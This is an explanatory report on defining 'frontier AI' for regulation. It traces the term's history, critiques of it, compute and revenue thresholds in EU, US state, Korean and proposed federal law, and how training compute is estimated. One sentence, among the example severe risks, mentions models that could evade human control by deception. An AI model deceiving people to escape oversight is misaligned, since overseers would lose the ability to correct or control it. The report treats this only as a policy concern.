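# Frontier AI: deciding what counts and what must be known about its development

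## What frontier AI means and where the term came from

Governments, companies and researchers use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes as better models appear. The term came into wide use in 2023, and by 2026 it appeared in company safety policies, US state laws and proposed federal legislation. Some people call a model "frontier" if it matches or surpasses the best models of its day, while others also require that it could do severe harm.

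Frontier models need a separate category partly because "AI" covers many different kinds of software. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, lists outputs as varied as a suggested price, an email to a client and a deepfake video, and argues that rules have to fit the type of system. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a May 2025 hearing, treats the two technologies separately because they differ in what they can do and how they fail. An automated decision system uses historical data to make predictions for one narrow purpose. If it scores job applicants, it may well be unfair, and an inspector can test it for that without also having to check whether it can write malware.

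Somebody has to ask what the most advanced general models can do, and their developers may not know. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases its case for special rules on this problem. It argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that developers have trouble preventing misuse once a model is in wide use. Models can also spread quickly beyond the reach of their developers' safeguards. The paper proposes checks that include risk assessments before release, tests by outside experts and monitoring after release. These checks take time and money and would make little sense for a spam filter, so somebody has to define which models need them.

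### How a model comes to exist, and the words for each stage

A developer starts with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and an enormous collection of text and computer code, often with images. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This fairly simple method produces a surprisingly broad set of abilities, so one network can answer questions, translate, summarise and complete code. Researchers call such a network a foundation model, meaning a model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Generality is the breadth of that range of tasks. A program that only picks the next video for a viewer has very little generality, even if it picks well.

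Post-training comes next. The developer fine-tunes the network on chosen examples, or uses reinforcement learning to reward good outputs, so that the model follows instructions, works through longer problems and refuses some requests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, each a single operation, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Inference is when the finished model answers a question or carries out a task. It also uses computing power, and uses more when the model works longer on a problem.

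The public usually interacts with a system, which is a model together with the instructions, tools and safeguards that its developer has put around it. ChatGPT is a system, and the models underneath it have changed many times. The distinction matters when judging a model, because one that does poorly in a plain chat window may do much better with a web browser and a place to run code.

Most leading developers keep a model's parameters, or weights, on their own computers and sell access through a chatbot or an interface that other companies' software can call. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

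### The 2023 definitions

In a July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. By "severe" they meant large-scale physical harm or worldwide disruption of key social functions, whether through misuse or by accident. Their examples were models that could enable a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks with unprecedented skill, or evade human control by deception. In *Frontier AI*, a history of the phrase, Nerlich (2023) quotes the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called this the first proper definition he could find.

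The word "could" matters in this definition because many of the paper's safeguards, such as a risk assessment before training begins, apply before anyone can know whether the model will be dangerous. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous abilities would bring the rules in too late. To identify models that could be dangerous, Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at foundation models that advance the state of the art and, as a first way of finding those, at models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power. In practice, then, their test for potential danger is whether a model is ahead of existing ones. They expected this to be temporary. They wrote that once people had found some systems with dangerous capabilities, it would be possible to recognise training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even if those runs set no records.

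Their definition also leaves out narrow models, including some that are plainly dangerous. In one case the paper describes, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that the researchers predicted to be as deadly or worse. The definition excludes such a system on the grounds that someone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so laws aimed at that conduct are a better fit, and lawmakers should urgently close any gap in them. The exclusion depends more on how a model is built than on what it does, so a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a severe danger in one narrow field would still count.

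This division of labour seems reasonable, though it depends on the other laws existing. The exclusion also makes the name a poor guide to danger in general, because an AI system able to design nerve agents can fall outside this definition of frontier AI.

Anderljung and colleagues also called their own definition "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes" and said it was not clear where the line for sufficiently dangerous capabilities should lie. The definition does not specify how capable a "highly capable" model must be, or how likely a model must be to have dangerous capabilities before it counts as one that "could" have them. A great many models qualify if any chance above zero is enough, but perhaps none did in 2023 if the chance has to be better than even. The paper has an appendix on what a usable legal definition would need, and later lawmakers have mostly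 used numerical thresholds.

Three weeks after that paper, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, launched an industry body open only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. The announcement defined these, without mentioning danger, as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

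The British government used similar wording that October, before it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". On a literal reading, the companies' wording requires a model to beat every existing model, so two equally capable leaders would both fail to qualify, and a leading model would stop qualifying once another surpassed it. "Match or exceed" includes the whole leading group, but leaves open how close a model must come to count as a match, and on which tests.

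The Frontier Model Forum has since changed its definition. Its *Our mission* now defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least twelve months. The comparison can rest on ordinary performance benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. Suppose one company releases the best model in the world in March 2025, and a rival follows in June with a model slightly weaker than that but better than everything older. The rival's model would never have qualified under the 2023 wording, but under the present wording it qualifies until March 2026, when the stronger model completes its year in wide deployment. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art, to bring in more of the organisations that could contribute to its work.

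An unreleased model can meet the Forum's test, because the test doesn't require the model itself to be on sale. But it cannot raise the threshold for other models, because only widely deployed models set that threshold. The UK's phrase "today's most advanced models" might mean the best models that anyone can buy or the best that exist, and these are different if a company's internal model is well ahead of its products.

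### An old dangerous model and a new harmless one

The UK and Forum definitions use "frontier" in a relative sense, comparing a model with other models, whereas Anderljung and colleagues used it in a danger sense, based on the harm a model could do to people. When the best models are also the only dangerous ones, both senses cover the same models, so nobody has to choose between them.

Now imagine an open-weight model that leads the field in its year and gives a non-expert real help in making a biological weapon. Two years later a dozen models outperform it. In the relative sense it has left the frontier, and on the Forum's membership test it left some time ago. Yet the file on people's hard drives is the same file, and the help it gives is exactly as good as before. It may even be a greater danger than it was, because more people have a copy and the computers needed to run it have become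 cheaper. In the danger sense nothing has happened that would take it out of the category. (Better defences could do so, if vaccines or screening of DNA orders blunted the threat, but that is a change in the world and not in the ranking of models.)

The best models of 2023 were frontier AI by the UK government's definition but did not yet appear dangerous to the researchers who had defined the term by danger. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for the Bletchley summit, gives as examples the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A few months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote the danger definition, had said that the foundation models then deployed did not yet appear to have capabilities posing severe risks to public safety as they defined them. They added that regulators would be prudent to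 assume that the next generation could have such capabilities.

Anyone classifying a model should therefore first decide what the classification is for. The relative sense is the right one for finding new abilities, since these will tend to appear first in the most advanced models. It is a bad guide to which existing models need safeguards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that AI governance should not be limited to them, because models behind the frontier can be dangerous too.

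Fixed numerical thresholds become outdated as technology advances. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives the example of US export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. Officials set a threshold for computing speed but had to revise it six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up, and the controls became less and less effective. The review calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, in which a law regulates a proxy for what lawmakers care about and the proxy becomes less accurate over time. Regulating frontier AI by training compute can fail this way at two points, because training compute is a proxy for being at the frontier, and being at the frontier is a proxy for being dangerous.

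### From a neutral phrase to state law

Long before these definitions, people described technology as "frontier" in a positive sense, meaning cutting-edge. Nerlich found that the Oxford English Dictionary illustrates the adjective with a 1955 line about guided missiles, which emphasized innovation despite the weapons' danger. In a news database, she found "frontier AI" from about 2018, quite often in Chinese sources and with a neutral meaning. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported on plans by China's science minister, Wan Gang, to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article she found with the phrase, from 2019, was about AI in medicine.

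The term "frontier AI" took on its danger sense in the summer of 2023, and the British government adopted that sense almost at once. In April the government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September, according to Nerlich, this had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. The announcement explained the new name in the danger sense, with wording close to that of a blog post in which Anderljung and two co-authors had summarised their paper. In October the government introduced its summit with the relative definition, so it had defined the term in two different ways within about two months. The reason is a guess, but the relative wording may have been easier to bring to a summit because it doesn't require any company to concede that its product is dangerous.

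The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, with room for around 100 participants. According to the UK chair's statement, the Bletchley Declaration recorded "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI" and of its risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the countries present also agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science. That project became the International AI Safety Report.

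At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies brought the term into company policy by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, reports four later signatories and twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By then the relative sense was becoming the usual one in scholarship too. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a journal article on how these companies should check their own risk management, takes its definition from the Seoul summit documents, including the phrase "match or exceed".

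Legislators then adopted the term. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) gave the governor recommendations that informed SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 place duties on a "frontier developer", identified chiefly by training compute. By June 2026 the term was also common in Washington. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in which OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on frontier AI, the White House had just issued an executive order on advanced AI, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft bill. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, explains the term to Washington readers in the relative sense. Sexton accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that keep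 changing and that consider capability.

Despite all this use, the term is still imprecise. The Institute for Law & AI found that writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. This does little harm in conversation but can cause problems in a statute, because courts in many countries give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, which may not be what the experts who proposed it had in mind.

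### Objections to the word

Some critics want to drop the term altogether. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) calls in its subtitle for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'". The criticism has two parts that people often conflate. One is about the metaphor and whom it makes look good, and the other is about which harms receive attention.

Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that big technology companies use the idea of a frontier to excuse exploitation and a lack of accountability. In the American imagination, a frontier is a place for bold pioneers where the law has not yet arrived. Companies that describe their work this way draw on that appeal but omit the history of westward expansion. The essay, available on Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, cites the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 attributed the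 whole national character to that expansion. Sanders and Schneier write that people have generally acknowledged how disastrous the expansion was only in the past thirty years or so.

This has some merit, but the regulatory writers of 2023 used the same word as a warning, and Nerlich compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. A lawmaker who dislikes the associations of "frontier" can also keep the category and give it another name. The European Union's closest category has the unglamorous name "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

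The complaint about attention is harder to address because a new name would not resolve it. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the Bletchley summit, wrote beforehand that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined the term, and that the risks to be discussed were "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI, pointed to systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that are inaccurate and biased against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. After the summit, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, argued that the event involved an effort at "safety washing".

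Stilgoe's history is only partly right. The phrase was in print by 2018, so OpenAI did not coin it. Industry did contribute to the 2023 definition. Of the paper's 24 listed authors, four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft, and OpenAI put the paper on its website. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes. The relative definition is more closely tied to the companies, since the Forum's founders published a version of it three months before the government did.

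Defenders of a narrow category respond to concerns about present harms by saying that it adds to general AI rules without replacing any of them. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems need urgent attention and that frontier regulation should "complement and bolster" efforts to address them by covering one resource-intensive part of the field. The UK government took a similar position on its summit, which concentrated on misuse and loss of control. It called misinformation, bias and mass automation serious, and assigned them to existing international processes and domestic policy.

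That is a good answer to anyone who fears that a frontier law would cancel a discrimination law, but a weaker one to Stilgoe, whose complaint was about the agenda. Ministers have limited time, and holding a summit on two categories of risk is a choice about how to use it, despite what the introduction says about complementing other work. Settling the point would require evidence on whether attention to frontier models led governments to do less about present harms, and neither the critics nor the defenders offered any.

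The charge that the risks are imaginary is different because it can go out of date. In October 2023, Anderljung and colleagues believed something close to it about the models then on sale, but they disagreed with Stilgoe about future models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends this kind of forecasting, provided that forecasters stay humble and consider only futures that people can understand reasonably well from current knowledge of the technology and the society around it. As each new generation of models arrives, people can test what the models do, so part of the dispute no longer depends on forecasting.

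## Writing a legal definition of frontier AI

A company about to start a large training run needs to know whether the law will treat the resulting model as frontier AI, and it could not have found out from any of the 2023 definitions. A drafter has to turn a phrase like "highly capable" into a test that a company can apply to itself and a court can enforce. If the term stays vague, some companies will comply with rules that don't bind them and others will break rules by accident, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, and the public will pay for the litigation that follows.

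In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues say that a usable definition should cover only models that there is good reason to think dangerous, and should let developers tell before training whether a planned model will fall under it. These aims conflict because the best evidence that a model is dangerous comes from testing it, and developers can't test a model before they train it. Much of the drafting since 2023 has been an attempt to get around this problem.

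### Model, system or company

Laws put duties on people and companies, so a law that "regulates models" uses some fact about a model to decide who has those duties. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, for example, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Whoever provides such a model has duties, which are heavier if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

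Hundreds of products may be built on one model, so it makes sense to regulate the model itself rather than each product separately. But a model keeps changing. Its developer continues training it after the first run and may keep a stronger version in-house. Article 3 of the EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. California's SB 53 covers a company once it has begun training a qualifying model, even if it never releases the model.

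South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems, which are closer than models to what people use. But one model can be used in thousands of systems, and many of the companies that build them had no part in training it and can't say how much computing power the training took.

The American state laws define frontier developers as well as frontier models. Under SB 53, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is a frontier model, and a company that has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional obligations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. So did a Republican bill in Utah, HB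 286, which died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What triggers coverage

Drafters keep choosing training compute because a company can estimate it before a run begins and others can check it afterwards, although it can be hard to count. Officials based the usual threshold of 10^26 operations on the models of the time. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable of these had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so nobody knew what a model above the threshold would be able to do. The threshold hasn't changed since, but better training methods now get more from each operation, so a model below it can do things that once required a model above it.

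The number of parameters and the size of the training data are just as easy to measure, but they track performance less closely. A definition can also take account of the kind of data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. This lower threshold covered some of the narrow models that Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws.

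Training cost is another possible trigger, as in California's SB 1047. The state senate's May 2024 version covered a model trained with either more than 10^26 operations or enough computing power that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model only if it both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

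The May version, but not the final one, would have covered a hypothetical 2027 model that used 4 × 10^25 operations but performed as well as the 10^26-operation models of 2024. The same is true of a hypothetical 2030 model that used 3 × 10^26 operations on chips so cheap that the run cost $60 million. As *Legal Considerations* points out, the performance test guarded against the law covering too little as methods improved, while the cost test guarded against it covering too much as chips became cheaper. The cost test would have changed nothing at first, because any run above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million.

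Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. That objection applies to any definition based on size alone, including the one in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

A drafter could skip these proxies and write capability into the law, as the EU did, at least formally. Its legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. That definition is nearly the wording of the 2023 Bletchley summit and just as vague about what counts as a match. Executive Order 14409 goes further and relies on a classified test of cyber capability. A capability test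 doesn't go out of date when training methods improve, but nobody can apply it before the model exists, so it is a poor basis for rules about training.

Executive Order 14110 also had a broader definition based on risk. It covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards to prevent such uses. This was sensible, because people can remove or bypass safeguards. A risk test can also exempt a capable but harmless model. However, a regulator has to measure the risk first, which is harder than measuring capability.

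*Legal Considerations* describes the less familiar option of defining a frontier model as one that regulators do not yet understand, which fits the word "frontier" rather well. The US Toxic Substances Control Act similarly treats any chemical as new unless it appears on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency, and new chemicals must be licensed. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it, and someone would have to decide when that had happened. A well-understood model can still be dangerous, so this test could only work alongside other rules for known dangers.

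Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use. The seven criteria for judging systemic risk in Annex XIII of the EU Act include the number of registered end users. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But a model kept inside a company has no customers, and it takes only one customer to build a bioweapon with a model's help. Revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger. It measures whether a company can afford to comply, which is a fair reason to vary companies' duties but a weak reason to decide which companies have duties in the first place.

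Finally, an authority can name the models that the definition covers. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, using the Annex XIII criteria, which include parameters, data, compute and test results. Designation can cover a model that meets no numerical threshold. But the developer can't predict designation, and the Commission needs good information about a model that its developer may have had no duty to report.

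### Whether a company can contest the result

Under Article 51 of the EU Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will be met. Under Article 52, the provider can argue when it notifies the Commission that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still treated as posing systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision.

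The state laws have no such procedure. California's law counts a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations as a frontier model, but not a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25. *Legal Considerations* describes the EU threshold as sufficient but not necessary for coverage, unlike the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which was both. The EU threshold isn't quite sufficient, though, because a provider can rebut the presumption.

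This difference helps explain how the EU can use a compute threshold ten times lower than the American one. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can apply to have it excluded, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. A fixed threshold allows neither correction, so its drafters have more reason to set it high and accept that it will miss some dangerous models. The drawback of the EU method is that providers and the Commission have to argue about what a model can do, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also probably favours companies with large legal departments.

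### Who may change it

The United States can define frontier AI in a statute or leave the definition to an agency. An agency has more expertise than a legislature and can act faster, but still not very fast. *Legal Considerations* estimates that the usual process of publishing a proposed rule, taking comments and answering them takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. A statute takes more effort to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court.

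Agency definitions have also become easier to challenge in court. In 2010 the US Department of Energy, which had power to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", issued a rule that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under the doctrine of the time. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, so a court would now decide for itself which reading was better. An agency that defined an ambiguous statutory phrase like "frontier model" could face the same kind of suit.

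Congress can avoid most of this by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term. Congress then has to decide how broad that power should be. If the agency can only adjust the compute figure, it may be unable to fix the definition when compute stops being the right measure. A very broad power would let unelected officials choose whom to regulate, and it might exceed constitutional limits on how much Congress can delegate.

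Existing laws and bills have made quite different choices here:

- The EU Act tells the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can move the line up or down, and it can add benchmarks.
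- California's Department of Technology can only recommend. Its first assessment of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" is due by 1 January 2027, with another every year after that, and the legislature then has to act. SB 53 tells the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.
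- South Korea's act leaves the compute figure to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new statute.
- SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figures from 2027, but not the $100 million.

Under the leading federal bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and companies that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, but oddly could only *increase* them. Raising the money thresholds for inflation seems harmless. But more efficient algorithms make smaller training runs more capable, so the compute threshold will most likely need to be lowered, and only Congress could do that.

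### The laws side by side

| Measure | What it covers | Compute line | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Above 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | High-impact capabilities; designation by the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models and their developers | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier models and their developers | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers |
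| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models and their developers | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI systems | 10^26, set by decree | The decree can change without a new act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, a bill) | Frontier models and three tiers of developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion ("large"); above $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") |
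| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Covered models | Above 10^26, until an agency reset it | Training cost above $100 million; lower lines for fine-tuning a covered model |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Dual-use foundation models | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | A broader definition based on dangerous tasks |

The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act had a wider definition that also covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can have much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the computing power, so a threshold based only on computing power is likely to miss it.

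The UK has no statute that defines frontier AI, and its summit wording is not legally binding. China has no close equivalent either. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and they require security assessments of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules are based on a service's possible effects on society, not on how much computing power went into it.

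Two invented companies illustrate the differences. A start-up trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, earns $15 million a year, and has spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years. A rich firm trains its best model with 9 × 10^25 operations, earns $80 billion a year, and has spent $20 billion on AI over the same three years.

If both companies sell in Europe, the EU presumes that both models have systemic risk, regardless of revenue. In California, New York and Illinois, only the start-up is a frontier developer, and it has the basic duties. In South Korea, only the start-up's model reaches the compute threshold.

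The FRONTIER Act would give the same result as the state laws, though the start-up would only narrowly avoid being a large developer. It has spent enough to count as one, but it has earned $45 million in 36 months and the bill requires more than $50 million. If it earned $17 million a year, it would move up a tier and have to publish a safety framework and pay for annual audits. The rich firm meets both financial tests for a very large developer but has no duties, because it has never trained a frontier model.

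The rich firm can lose that position quickly, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. If the firm uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on post-training, its total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and it goes from no duties to the heaviest ones. A firm that knows this can plan to stop just below the threshold. Any threshold produces some odd results for cases close to it, but here a firm could face the full set of duties for one version of a model and none for another version that may be nearly the same.

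### Regulating companies instead

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the law should regulate the few large companies at the frontier, identified by something like their total yearly spending on AI research and development. The rich firm in the example would then be covered however it divided up its training.

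One of their arguments is that some risks come from what a company does, not from any one finished model. A company can be careless with security, use a powerful model internally before anyone outside knows about it, or make a research discovery that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A rule that begins with a model can miss these problems. They also think that compute thresholds will work less well as developers rely less on one huge training run and more on reinforcement learning and on longer computation when the model is in use. And regulators already supervise whole companies in fields such as banking, where one dangerous product is only part of the worry.

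The most serious objection is that a small company could develop a dangerous model while spending far less than the threshold. A start-up might do so with good ideas and cheap chips, and so might a group that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. Supporters can reply that dangerous abilities will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so supervising those companies gives everyone else some warning. That is probably true of new abilities, but the argument is weaker for old ones, which become cheaper to reproduce every year.

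A spending test may also catch the wrong large companies, such as a retailer that spends a billion dollars on warehouse robots and recommendation software without building anything like a frontier model. Spending is also harder to measure than computation. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, which leaves accountants to decide how much of a shared data centre belongs in the total. The Act does count affiliates together, so a company can't avoid the test simply by splitting its AI work among subsidiaries.

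A company test doesn't remove the need to define models, either. Somebody still has to decide which of a covered company's many models need a risk assessment before release.

The American laws look like a compromise between the two approaches, but they give the company test a smaller role than Ball and Ramakrishnan want. A company must first have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, and its revenue and spending matter only after that. They can therefore reduce the number of companies with heavy duties but cannot bring in a company below the compute threshold. To cover the rich firm, Congress would have to include companies that meet either test, and it would then need a way to exempt the retailer.

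### The federal bills and the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute defined a frontier model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill was referred that day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and listed no later action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

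Section 9 of the bill would pre-empt, or override, some state laws. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets. The word "new" could lead to disputes over whether these existing laws would survive. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws.

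This is narrower than an earlier House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft includes a three-year pre-emption of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the pre-emption, Broadband Breakfast reports. Dean W. Ball makes the case for a single national rule in the findings of his draft statute, which describe a growing "patchwork" of state and local rules that burdens interstate commerce and fragments safety practices. So far, though, the main state laws on frontier developers use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so their definitions, at least, are fairly uniform.

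The White House has tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a state law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The advocacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and SB 53's requirements stay the same unless a court rules against California.

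On 19 November, after Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, Trahan released a new outline of the bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

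A floor requires deciding which of two laws is stricter, and the definitions make that hard. Suppose the new version keeps the July thresholds. A frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $300 million on AI over three years is "large" in California but not under the federal bill. One that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over the same period is "large" under the federal bill but not in California. Each law is stricter for one of these companies, so a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or company by company.

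## Counting the computing power used in training

The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the American states, but developers have to estimate the total for a model because no meter in a data centre measures it. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) describes two common methods, one starting from the design of the model and the other from the chips that trained it.

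### Estimating from the model

1. Find the number of parameters that the model uses to process each token.
2. Find the number of tokens that it processed in training, counting a token again each time it comes round again.
3. Multiply the two numbers, then multiply the result by 6.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which is small for ordinary texts but grows when a developer trains on very long ones.

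Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is almost four times the EU threshold but well below California's.

Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. For these models, step 1 calls for the number of active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens give about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold. A LessWrong post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates about 3 × 10^24 operations for the pre-training of two later Chinese models,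 DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2.

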